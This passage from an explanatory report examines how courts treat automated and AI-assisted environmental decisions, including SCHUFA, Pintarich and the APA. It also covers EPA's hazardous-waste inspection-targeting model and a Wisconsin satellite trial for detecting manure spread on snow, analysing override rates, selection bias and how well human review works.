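The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If a score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The customer could then ask both organisations and still not get an answer.

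The judgment also limits governments that want to authorise automated decisions by law. Article 22 does not list the safeguards such a law must contain, but the Court held that they include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to comment on the decision and to challenge it. A country that authorised automatic fines for individual farmers would therefore have to let each farmer have a person intervene in the decision.

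### An inspector who nearly always follows the score

Suppose a software company sells an environmental agency a risk score for every farmer in a region, and an inspector visits nearly everyone who scores above a certain number and nobody below it. After SCHUFA, the agency cannot be sure that the inspector's involvement keeps the scores outside Article 22. If the scores count as decisions, they need a legal basis with safeguards, and each farmer can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind their score.

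However, the comparison with a bank loan is weak. Being refused a loan is serious, while an inspection takes a day or so and may lead to no action. A farmer would have a better argument if a high score nearly always led to a fine or the loss of a permit. A limited company could not use Article 22 in any case.

The number of organisations involved also matters. The Court was concerned about a gap because SCHUFA knew how the score worked and the bank did not. An agency that builds its own model has that information and makes the final decision, so the gap may not exist. It does exist when an agency buys scores from a company that keeps its method secret.

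It is also unclear how strong "strongly" is, because the Court gave no percentage. The obvious evidence would be the *override rate*, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change or reject, but a low rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers checked the outputs. If 95 out of 100 flags are correct, a careful inspector will accept about 95 of them. But two-thirds of the flags from the tool in the earlier example were wrong, so an inspector who accepted 95 out of 100 can hardly have been checking. A judge would have to know the tool's precision as well as the override rate, and agencies rarely publish either.

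### Delegation and fettered discretion

Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries have much older rules about officials who let someone else decide. An official who receives a power from Parliament generally cannot hand it to another person or body without legal authority. Ministers are a partial exception, since civil servants can act in their name. Officials also may not *fetter* their discretion by following a policy so rigidly that no argument could change the result.

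The English case *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) involved both rules. A company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission under a policy of never allowing this on such land if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though it was formally the housing minister's. If a permit office refused every application that its software scored as risky, an applicant could make much the same argument.

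A fixed threshold can still be lawful. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, decided the same year, a government department had a policy of refusing investment grants for any item costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an agency may set a score above which it normally acts, provided someone will seriously consider a food plant's explanation of why its score is wrong.

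These rules are easiest to enforce when the official has admitted to giving up the decision, as the housing minister did when stating the policy. Automation bias produces no such admission, because the official remains free to disagree with the software. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the UK civil service by Zerilli and co-authors, treats the bias as a problem of procedural fairness. This seems a better fit than these rules, because a fair procedure gives people a real chance to change the decision-maker's mind, and an official who habitually assumes the software is right may read a plant's objections without really considering them.

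Someone challenging the decision on this basis would need evidence that the hearing was only a formality, such as records showing that the official spent seconds on each file or gave identical answers to different objections. They would not have to prove that the official had handed over the power to decide. Agencies may not keep such records, and a court is unlikely to infer bias just because a computer was involved.

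### Whether a decision needs a mental process

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the more basic question of whether a decision exists if nobody has made up their mind. Pintarich owed tax and interest. An official entered some details into a template, and the tax office's system generated a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which appeared to include the interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest, arguing that nobody had ever decided to waive it.

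Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision ordinarily requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, followed by an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act with no conclusion behind it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that automated systems already make decisions without human mental input and that the legal idea of a decision has to take account of that.

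Requiring a human mind here allowed an agency to avoid being bound by its own letter. The same could happen to a food plant if it received an automated notice that its case was closed and an official later said that nobody had looked at the case. The rule could also help the plant, because a penalty notice that nobody had considered might not be valid. Automated orders to take debts from bank accounts in New South Wales later raised a similar problem. Parliament can change the result in either direction, and some Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as if the responsible official had made it.

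Kerr's view seems better for people who receive official letters, because they can't tell whether an official read the text, and the agency chose to use the template. But if an unread letter is a valid decision, anyone who wants to challenge it because nobody read it has to rely on another rule.

### Reasons and models in US courts

US judges mostly look at an agency's explanation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs most challenges to federal agencies, a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency can fail this test by relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooking an important part of the problem or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Lawyers call the duty to avoid these failures *reasoned decision-making*. The court normally judges the decision by the reasons the agency gave when it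 acted and the records behind them, not by new reasons the agency offers in court.

The classic statement on agencies' use of computer models comes from *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's limits on pollution from new coal-fired power plants. EPA had used computer forecasts to compare the effects of different limits, and both environmental groups and power companies sued. The court regarded models as useful and often essential, but also as imperfect and open to manipulation. It said the agency must therefore disclose its assumptions and data to the public, consider comments and admit uncertainty. It also insisted that the agency, not the computer, must bear "ultimate responsibility" for the policy it chooses.

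Lawyers usually quote the words about responsibility, but an agency takes responsibility for whatever it signs, so those words add little by themselves. The safeguards about data and assumptions are easier to test and closely resemble what the Dutch court required 36 years later.

In *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), EPA lost even though it was clear who was responsible. EPA had used a model called CRSTER to forecast how sulphur dioxide would spread from two plants beside Lake Erie. The court found this arbitrary and capricious because EPA had not validated the model for that use. The court relied on the history of the Clean Air Act to justify a "searching review" and rejected EPA's argument that judges should simply defer to the agency on scientific and computer models.

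Judges may now defer more to agencies, at least in some cases. In May 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges should largely defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an environmental impact statement (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). That ruling concerned a different statute from the Ohio case and did not involve AI, but an agency that uses AI to help write an impact statement would cite it.

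### Proposed minimum standards for AI

Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the policy organisation Governing for Impact, try to apply these principles to language models in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, their contribution to a 2026 symposium. They start with an extreme case in which a model picks a regulation to change, writes the justification and answers the public's comments, and officials approve the result after barely reading it. The example is based on a leaked plan from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal to remove a regulation.

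Ascher and Lewis argue that the APA already requires more than this. An agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. Officials would also have to think through the policy themselves and consider significant comments. Earlier decisions suggest that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of comments can be unlawful, and Ascher and Lewis see the same danger in AI summaries. This could matter for the pilot in EPA's Region 8 office, where generative AI summarises comments and drafts replies.

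They also apply the rule against closed minds to language models. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", although they know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. A language model that tends to agree with its instructions might be unable to change its answer in response to a valid objection. But the rule applies to the decision-maker, so this argument would help only if the official had really left the decision to the model.

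Ascher and Lewis describe their analysis as provisional and leave milder uses of AI, which include most environmental uses, for later work. An official who reads an AI draft for two hours and corrects it is using AI in a much milder way than the DOGE plan, and Ascher and Lewis's standards don't settle whether two hours is enough.

The editors' closing essay, Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, reports the view of two other contributors, Jones and Ünel, that if a rule contains adequate reasons, a court probably won't examine how the agency used AI to produce them unless something outside the rule makes the court suspicious. This seriously weakens a test based on reasons, because language models are very good at writing them. Dooling, one of the editors, would go further than Ascher and Lewis and treat any AI-written justification for a regulation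 as unlawful. That would be hard to enforce if agencies don't disclose which passages a model wrote.

Crews, another contributor, warns that asking judges for more disclosure could backfire. The closest US equivalent to the Dutch rule comes from *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 case about EPA's limits on cement plants. Lawyers use it to argue that agencies must disclose the technical basis of their rules. Judges now pay closer attention to the text of statutes, and Crews thinks that using the case to demand information about AI might lead a court to overturn that precedent.

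No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agency's use of AI made an environmental decision unlawful. Notice & Comment still describes APA litigation over agency AI as a future possibility. The Dutch judgments come closest, but they concern AERIUS, which applies formulas and maps that people prepared rather than rules it learned from data. The duty to disclose choices, data and assumptions would be harder to apply to a trained model, because its developers may know all the data and still be unable to explain why it flagged a particular farm.

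### Two fines under four tests

To see how the tests differ in practice, suppose an agency fines an individual farmer for polluting a stream. In one version, the official signs the notice without reading it, but the software has drafted accurate reasons and the agency has published everything about the model. In the other, the official studies the file for a day and then relies partly on a score from a secret commercial model. The table gives the likely result of each test in both versions, ignoring differences between countries.

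| Test | What the judge examines | Unread notice, published model | Careful official, secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, fettering and *Pintarich* | The official's mind, as far as the evidence reveals it | The fine is vulnerable if the farmer can prove that nobody considered the case | The fine probably stands |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the decision depends on the automated output | Article 22 applies, so the agency needs a legal basis and safeguards | The result depends on how often officials depart from the score |
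| Reasoned decision-making under the APA | The stated reasons and the records behind them | The fine probably stands | The fine is vulnerable if the reasons depend on a score that the agency can't explain |
| AERIUS | Whether outsiders can check the choices, data and assumptions | The fine probably stands if the published material supports it | The fine is vulnerable |

The Dutch test is useful in environmental cases because companies and neighbours who object to a permit can also rely on it, and nobody has to prove what an official was thinking. But an agency could satisfy it without any official reading the file. To know whether human review had achieved anything, a court would need to see both the model and some record of what the reviewer did with its output.

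## Choosing which sites to inspect

EPA and the states regulate more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and can inspect fewer than a tenth of them in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). Agencies therefore have to choose which sites to inspect, and some now use a risk model to help. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA emphasises that its inspectors and scientists make the final enforcement decisions. But that assurance means little for sites that no inspector visits because their risk scores are too low.

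### How a model ranks sites

One example is EPA's only deployed high-impact AI, a tool that helps enforce the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste. Fellows at DSSG, a data science fellowship programme, built an early version from the results of every inspection over 15 years. They matched each result with what EPA knew about the site at the time, including its record under other environmental laws. EPA staff suggested further clues. For example, sites that had underreported their waste might be more likely to break the rules, so the fellows calculated past underreporting and added it to the data.

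*Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) describes a later version, built at the University of Chicago, with tens of thousands of variables. It uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether anyone inspected the site in the last year, and the next might be whether the site broke the rules in the last five years or shipped more than five tons of waste. The model combines many trees to give each site a score, which is the estimated probability that an inspection would find a severe violation. The agency sorts the sites by score, and staff pick from the list.

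Developers usually test such a model on past data. Greenstone's team trained theirs on data from 2000 to 2013 and compared its predictions with what inspectors found in 2014. DSSG measured precision only among the top-ranked facilities, because EPA could visit just 4 percent of facilities a year. This is sensible if the aim is to save inspectors' time, but a model could get a perfect result while ranking thousands of violators too low for a visit.

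### Only inspected sites have known outcomes

The hazardous waste model's data cover only about 2 percent of sites, according to the abstract of *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, a paper on the model and its field test. Inspectors chose those sites based on their own knowledge or government priorities rather than at random. This causes *selection bias*, which means that patterns among the inspected sites may not hold among the rest.

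If EPA has rarely inspected small electroplating workshops, the model has to predict their risk from what inspectors found at other kinds of business. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such predictions may be wrong, and that nobody can measure the accuracy of people or machines on cases without known outcomes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing and child welfare among the fields with this problem. If the workshops get low scores, inspectors stay away, and the next version of the model has no better data about them.

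The inspection records also depend on how strict each inspector was. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a paper on algorithms in law and public policy, warns that a model trained on these records may send more visits to the areas with the strictest inspectors. Checking the sites it flags would not expose this error, because the same strict inspectors would go back and find violations again.

### The field test of the hazardous waste model

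Tests on past data have the same weakness. If the model picks a site that nobody inspected in 2014, there is no result to compare with the prediction. According to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, the model did better than EPA's own choices on past data, but regulators were not convinced, so the lab proposed testing the two against each other in the field.

The test covered large quantity generators, which are sites that produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of an especially dangerous kind called acute waste. EPA staff and the model each picked their top sites from those eligible for inspection that year. *Are Inspections Going to Waste?* (Meckel 2019) reports that the test ran for several years, with each side choosing half of the sites. Inspectors visited the sites, and a visit counted as a hit if they found a severe violation.

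The published results look inconsistent, partly because some come from past data and others from the field. ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting* (2022), a short summary of the project, gives another figure without stating which of the two it comes from.

| Model's improvement over EPA's choices | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* | Past data |
| 47% | ACT-IAC | Not stated, but close to the results on past data |
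| 50% | Greenstone; Meckel | Past data |
| "80%" (hit rates of 22% for EPA and 40% for the model) | Greenstone | Field test, preliminary |
| 79% | *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* | Field test |
| 82% | University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab | Field test |

The 82 percent is probably the unrounded preliminary result, since 40 divided by 22 is 1.82. Another page from the lab, *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, presents it as "results to date". The 79 percent probably comes from more complete data. The difference hardly matters. If EPA's staff found severe violations on 22 percent of their visits, a 79 percent improvement gives the model a hit rate of 39 percent instead of 40. Either way, about three in five of the sites the model chose had no severe violation.

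The definition of a hit matters more. DSSG's early version predicted violations of any kind. The fellows had considered predicting only those that led to formal enforcement, as a sign of seriousness, but formal enforcement took a year and a half on average and once took 27 years, so many recent serious cases would have looked like clean sites in the data. The later model predicts severe violations, though the public summaries of the field test don't define "severe". Severe violations are much rarer than violations in general. Between 2020 and 2024, 53 percent of inspections at large generators found at least one violation, according to figures in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026).

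The test is good evidence that the model chose better than EPA's staff among large generators. But neither the slides nor the abstract includes the number of inspections, or whether inspectors knew if the model or the staff had picked a site. Inspectors who knew might have searched some sites harder than others. Greenstone also estimated that using the model nationwide would find 214 more severe violators a year from EPA's roughly 1,190 hazardous waste inspections. That estimate assumes the model would do equally well at the other kinds of site EPA inspects, and at sites it ranks lower.

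### Whether inspectors follow the scores

The EPA field test compared people against a model. In everyday use, people work with the model and can ignore it, and the test didn't measure how well that works.

The closest evidence comes from restaurant inspections. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) examines a health inspection department that gave its inspectors lists of restaurants to visit, combining the inspectors' own top choices with those of two algorithms. The algorithms' choices had over 50 percent more violations than the inspectors' own, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. The researchers found little sign that inspectors had good reasons for this, such as shorter journeys, overdue inspections or more serious violations. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate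 than one's own judgement, is an unlikely explanation because the department had not told inspectors that algorithms were involved. The inspectors seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb about which restaurants were risky.

Staff sometimes have information that the software lacks. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which an algorithm replaced managers in assigning penalty cases to analysts. Analysts finished about 40 percent of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm did. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm did not do. In a separate part of the experiment, the agency added suggested completion dates to some cases, which raised the on-time rate by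 about 4 percentage points.

The Peruvian algorithm assigned work and did not choose polluters, so the two results don't contradict each other. They mean that an override could be a mistake or could reflect real knowledge, and an agency has to measure which is more common. *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project listing from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a proposed trial that would do this for Clean Air Act inspections. The Chicago researchers have built a model that they estimate could almost double the rate at which inspectors find violations. They would give inspectors access to the model's scores in stages and use those still waiting as a comparison group.

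The researchers would survey and interview inspectors before and after, to learn whether they follow the scores, ignore them or adapt them to what they already know. They would use administrative and satellite data to measure the effect on inspections and pollution. The satellite data could be especially useful because it can cover plants that no inspector visits. The trial does not appear to have begun. J-PAL lists it under its Winter 2026 funding round and still describes it as a proposal, and there seems to be no public registration or announcement that it has started.

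### Choosing what to predict

Even inspectors who make perfect use of the scores depend on an earlier choice about what the model should predict. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, using an EPA water pollution initiative that aimed to halve the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance" by 2022. A facility falls into this category if, for example, it exceeds a limit by any amount four times within two quarters, or by a large margin twice. Every facility in the category counts the same, however much it pollutes.

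The Stanford team built two models from the same 27 inputs. One predicted whether a facility would be in significant noncompliance because of its discharges. The other predicted how far the facility would exceed its limits, on a scale that combined all its pollutants. The team then simulated EPA's choices by selecting the same number of facilities from the top of each model's ranking. About half of the facilities were in both groups.

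| What the model predicted | Share of chosen facilities in significant noncompliance | Average excess pollution on the combined scale |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the facility is in significant noncompliance | 97% | 116 |
| How far it exceeds its limits | 87% | 210 |

The first model was right more often, but the facilities it picked had much less excess pollution. An agency that compared the two models by precision would choose the first and miss more of the worst polluters. This can matter a lot because a few facilities account for much of the excess. Among the 1,590 facilities that had individual permits, reported nitrogen and were in significant noncompliance, one accounted for 40 percent of the total excess, measured as a percentage over the limit. The half closest to their limits together accounted for 1.8 percent.

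The choice also affects who gets protection. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Regulatory Fairness Through Machine Learning* (2021) points out that EPA's target steers enforcement towards smaller facilities in rural and mostly white areas. As a result, less attention goes to the worst violators, which are more often in densely populated areas with many minority residents. The racial difference was small, though. Minority residents made up about 19 percent of the population around the facilities picked by the second model and 16.7 percent around those picked by the first. The second model also doesn't measure harm directly. It treats exceeding a nitrogen limit by 50 percent as equal to exceeding a phosphorus limit by the same percentage, whatever the effect on the river.

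Before anyone built a model, EPA had also decided to cover only individual permits, each written for one facility, and to postpone general permits, which cover many similar facilities at once. About 42 percent of sewage treatment plants had general permits, largely because of how their states organised permitting. A plant could therefore be eligible for the list while a similar one across the state border was not.

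An inspector who visits every site on the first model's list would find a violation almost every time and would have no reason to override the model. Nothing at those sites would show that a much worse polluter was further down the list, or was never on it. Someone would have to compare lists made with different targets, as the Stanford team did, to notice that.

### Violators with low scores

When inspectors visit a site that the model wrongly flagged, they correct the mistake, and it goes into the records that train the next model. But nobody visits a violator that gets a low score, so the agency has no record of that mistake.

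This gets worse as inspectors become scarcer. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse strict rankings for public services such as housing, where only people above a cut-off get help. As resources shrink, the relative gap between groups can become arbitrarily large. If small workshops mostly rank low on an inspection list, they will be the first to lose visits when the agency makes cuts. Such cuts are realistic, since EPA's hazardous waste inspections between late January and November 2025 were at their second-lowest level in 20 years, according to EDGI's *EPA’s Enforcement Report Press Release*, an annotated version of the agency's announcement.

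EPA expects inspectors to visit 20 percent of the large generators in each state every year, so that every site gets a visit within five years. Under this rule, a low score should only delay a visit. But the EPA Office of Inspector General found that 1,328 of 6,827 large generators had no full inspection from 2020 to 2024. Of the 38 states and territories that had committed to the standard plan, 15 reached every site. Another 15 had EPA's permission to follow a different plan for at least a year, for example to spend more time on smaller generators, and they inspected 65 percent of their large generators on average. The figures leave out California because of missing data. The inspector general did not investigate why sites were missed, so the figures don't show whether the model played a part.

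The inspected sites produced about 94 percent of the non-acute hazardous waste, so most of the missed sites were relatively small. North Carolina was an exception. It inspected 99 percent of its 218 large generators, but those sites produced only 60 percent of its non-acute waste, so the two or three it missed must have produced the other 40 percent. Counting sites, like counting violators, can hide such differences in size.

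Nobody knows how many of the 1,328 sites were breaking the rules. Applying the 53 percent rate from the inspected sites would be wrong because it is a share of inspections, not sites, and inspectors may have gone first or most often where they expected problems. EPA sets no specific inspection targets for smaller generators, so even less is known about them, and one with a low score may never get a visit.

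### Random inspections as a check

An agency can estimate how many severe violators it is missing by also inspecting some low-ranked sites at random. In the earlier example, inspectors visit the top 200 of 10,000 sites. Suppose they also visit 100 of the other 9,800, chosen by lottery, and find 5 severe violators. That suggests about 490 among the 9,800, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 1,100. These visits also reduce selection bias in the next model, because they supply outcomes for sites that would otherwise not have been inspected.

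However, random visits find fewer violators. If visits to the top sites find violators 40 percent of the time and random visits 5 percent of the time, replacing 100 top-site visits with random ones would find about 5 violators instead of 40. Making only 20 random visits would miss fewer violators, but if inspectors found one violator, the agency couldn't tell whether the true violation rate was 1 percent or 15.

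*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an environmental regulator in India. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the extra inspections to be random. The plants complied only slightly better, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. The regulator had been visiting the plants it thought dirtiest up to ten times a year, while half of all plants were visited less than once a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. Even so, they found that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

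This is a strong argument against replacing targeted inspections with random ones, but not against using a few random inspections to measure what targeting misses. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) develops a method of choosing tax audits that is meant to both catch tax evasion and estimate its extent across the population. An environmental agency could similarly pursue both aims with one inspection budget by giving every site some chance of a visit and recording those chances. It should also rotate inspectors among the randomly chosen sites, since otherwise a lenient inspector might make an area look cleaner than it is.

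For large generators, EPA may already have most of the data it needs to check the scores. Where a state inspects every site within five years, it inspects low-scoring sites too, so EPA could compare the results with the scores without extra visits. Smaller generators are not on such a cycle, so random inspections would be most informative there.

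## Checking what satellites and sensors detect

A risk score only estimates how likely a site is to break the rules, but a satellite image can show a particular event on a particular day, so a desk reviewer can compare the flag with the image before anyone drives to the site. In February and March 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources ran an unusually detailed test of how well this works, using software designed to detect manure on snowy fields. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, tracked the flags from the satellite images to the farms.

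### Manure on snow

Manure spread as fertiliser on frozen or snow-covered ground can run off into streams, polluting the water and killing fish. In February and March, Wisconsin generally bans large livestock farms from spreading liquid manure on any field, and solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ones. A farm counts as large if it has at least 1,000 "animal units", equal to 714 dairy cows or 2,500 pigs. To find violations, the state relies heavily on farms' own reports and on complaints from people who happen to notice a problem, but many fields are not visible from a road.

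A team at Stanford University trained an image-recognition model on satellite pictures, including 1,061 in which people had marked apparent manure. During the trial, the team aimed to run the model twice a week on new images of the land around large farms. The model drew a box around anything that resembled manure and gave each box a confidence score. Each pixel covers three metres of ground, so a streak of manure and a hedge can look much the same.

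The team analysed 40,995 images and sent the department 533 flags. All had a score above 0.5 and lay on fields where a large farm could spread manure at other times of year. In the desk review, central office staff judged whether each image was more likely than not to show manure, and passed 123 flags to regional specialists. The specialists visited fields and spoke to farmers and landowners. They confirmed manure in 64 cases and found 11 of those unlawful.

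Undark's *In Wisconsin, Satellites Spotlight Illegal Manure Spreading* (2024) describes one of the farmers the department contacted, Mark Zinke, who keeps more than 1,300 cows. He had forgotten about the 56 tons of bedding and manure on a frozen alfalfa field until he was contacted, and then admitted the mistake.

The article's totals, which come from a spreadsheet the department released after a public records request, differ somewhat from the paper's. They include 582 flags, 121 investigations and 9 violations, plus 22 cases in which staff never determined whether anyone had broken the law, a category the paper doesn't have. Neither account explains the difference, so the paper's figure of 11 violations may be less certain than it looks.

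### How much desk review improved the flags

The department dismissed 410 of the 533 flags, an override rate of 77 percent, so it was far from rubber-stamping them. Desk review seems to have helped, since specialists confirmed manure for only 12 percent of the original flags (64 of 533) but for 52 percent of those that passed the review (64 of 123).

A short formula shows how much this depends on the reviewer. Let p be the precision before review, c the share of wrong flags that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. Then:

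precision after review = p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The numerator is the correct flags that get through. The denominator is all the flags that get through, right or wrong.

Rothbacher and colleagues assumed that none of the dismissed flags showed manure, which makes w zero. On that assumption, 469 flags were wrong and the reviewers caught 410 of them, so c is about 87 percent. With p at 12 percent, precision after review is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.126), or 52 percent. If the reviewers had caught only half of the wrong flags, because they were tired or trusted the model too much, precision would have been about 21 percent. The specialists would then have had to investigate about 300 flags instead of 123 to find the same 64 cases of manure.

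Most of the wrong flags were dark shapes against the snow, such as hedges, trees, corn stubble and, in one case, newly installed solar panels. Staff found summer images of the same fields especially useful, because hedges are still visible in them. Staff also seem to have noticed things the model's score did not reflect. Flags with low scores were much less likely to be manure overall, but the few that passed desk review were manure about as often as the high-scoring ones.

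According to the paper, the model reduced the number of images staff had to review by 99.8 percent. The reduction from 40,995 images to 533 is actually 98.7 percent, but that is still enough to make an otherwise impossible job manageable.

Desk review also suited this task because manure often stays visible for days. Alerts from other sensors must be reviewed faster. A system called wpsWatch sends conservation teams near real-time alerts from camera traps in protected areas, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. If a reviewer took a day to check an alert about a poacher, the poacher would be gone.

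### Whether the reviewers dismissed real manure

The assumption that w is zero is convenient but mostly untested, because the specialists generally didn't visit the fields behind the 410 dismissed flags. False dismissals would not lower the 52 percent figure, which comes only from flags the specialists investigated. The table shows what the trial's numbers would mean if some of the dismissed flags had been manure.

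| Dismissed flags that showed manure | Precision before review (p) | Wrong flags caught (c) | Correct flags dismissed (w) | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 87% | 0% | 52% |
| 10% (41 flags) | 20% | 86% | 39% | 52% |
| 33% (137 flags) | 38% | 82% | 68% | 52% |

In the last row, the reviewers throw out two-thirds of the real cases, and the department's own results look exactly the same.

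The only direct evidence comes from the Environmental Law & Policy Center (ELPC), an advocacy group that had helped develop the model and ran its own trial at the same time. ELPC did no desk review. Its 15 volunteers drove about 4,300 miles to visit 383 flagged fields, could see 284 of them from public roads, and found manure on 93.

Fifty-seven flags went to both organisations. ELPC followed up on 24 that the department did not pursue, presumably because the department's reviewers had dismissed them. The volunteers reported manure in 8 of those 24.

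This is a good reason to doubt that w is exactly zero. The volunteers could have made mistakes, since they were looking from the road. In one of the five cases that both organisations followed up, a volunteer saw only snow where the department confirmed manure, perhaps because more snow had fallen. But all eight reports would have to be wrong for the assumption to hold even in this small group.

However, eight cases are far too few to estimate w. Even if the 24 flags had been a random sample of the dismissed ones, the true share with manure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 55 percent. The sample also wasn't random, because each time the model ran, each ELPC volunteer received only the five highest-scoring flags within 25 kilometres, and high-scoring flags are more likely to be manure. A third is therefore probably too high an estimate for all 410 dismissed flags.

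Some evidence also favours the reviewers. If they had dismissed a lot of manure, the department's confirmation rate should have been well below ELPC's for flags with the same score. The rates were similar, at about 35 percent for scores above 0.8 and under 10 percent for scores between 0.5 and 0.6. But Rothbacher and colleagues calculated these rates from all the flags they sent, including the nearly half of ELPC's cases in which volunteers never saw the field. ELPC's true rate was therefore probably higher, which makes the similarity less reassuring. The two organisations also covered different sets of fields.

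Only 11 of the department's 64 confirmed cases were unlawful, so manure behind a dismissed flag doesn't necessarily mean a missed violation. At that rate, the eight cases would include one or two violations. If a third of all dismissed flags had shown manure, the same rate would mean about 23 missed violations, twice as many as the department found. This is a guess, but it shows how much the untested assumption could matter.

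Stanford RegLab has published the images and the department's preliminary judgement on each flag in *Land application field trial data* (2024), so a second reviewer could still re-examine the dismissed flags. It is too late to visit the fields, which a proper audit would require.

Some manure never produced a flag. ELPC's volunteers came across 34 other cases of spreading while driving to flagged fields or going about their lives. Fourteen were outside the area that the model searched, two had scores too low for follow-up, and five had no usable location. The model had missed the other 13. When the researchers went back to the satellite images, they could see manure in only one of those cases, so even a careful reviewer with time to look at every image would have missed the rest. For many of these, the images were poor or missing.

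### Manure without a violation

So far, a "correct" flag has meant one that shows manure, which is a factual matter. The department also had to decide whether a large farm had broken the rules, a legal question that the model could not answer. The share of flags that count as useful is very different for the two questions.

| Stage | Flags remaining | Share with confirmed manure | Share found unlawful |
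|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the department | 533 | 12% | 2% |
| Passed desk review | 123 | 52% | 9% |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 100% | 17% |

The other 53 cases of manure were lawful for reasons that are hard or impossible to see from above:

- In 27 cases, staff concluded that someone had spread the manure before 1 February. It was still visible, or melting snow had exposed it again.
- In 23 cases, the manure came from a smaller farm, which the ban does not cover.
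- In 3 cases, the spreading complied with the rules for other, technical reasons.

The law also has an exception for emergencies such as broken equipment or unusual weather. According to *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, a farm must first get the department's verbal approval. A photograph would not show whether the farm had that approval.

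Examining the images more closely would not have helped much in telling lawful cases from unlawful ones. The researchers found almost no difference in the model's confidence between the two groups. The unlawful patches were about twice as large on average, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion.

The specialists used what they knew about the farms instead. They called smaller farms to confirm that the manure was theirs. One specialist visited a field, saw solid manure and ruled out the only large farm in the area, knowing that it produced liquid manure. Supporters of human review usually have this kind of local knowledge in mind, and in this trial it probably saved some large farms from being wrongly accused.

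Local knowledge can also be wrong, and the researchers checked some of it against older satellite images for the 27 cases that staff had attributed to January or earlier. In 11 cases the images showed that the manure was there before February. In 7 the researchers could only place the spreading between 30 January and 1 February, around the start of the ban, and in 4 they were unsure. In the other 5 the images suggested that someone had spread the manure in February. If all five were violations by large farms, the department's total would rise from 11 to 16.

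Rothbacher and colleagues considered whether staff might have been lenient, to stay on good terms with farmers or avoid paperwork. They thought this unlikely because the two organisations confirmed manure at similar rates, the images supported many of the early-spreading claims, and the specialists had been diligent. The similar rates aren't relevant to leniency about the law, because a specialist can confirm the manure and still accept a poor excuse for it. The evidence of diligence comes largely from the specialists' own accounts. The images are the best of the three reasons, but they leave those five doubtful cases, and no image can confirm which farm the manure came from in the other 23.

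Confusing the two questions can also make an agency look worse than it is. The Stanford researchers had earlier estimated about 700 to 1,200 instances of spreading in February and March 2022, months when the practice is "presumptively prohibited". If the 2023 trial is any guide, most of those could have been lawful.

### Why the department and ELPC disagreed

The two organisations largely agreed about how often the model found manure, but not about whether it was worth using.

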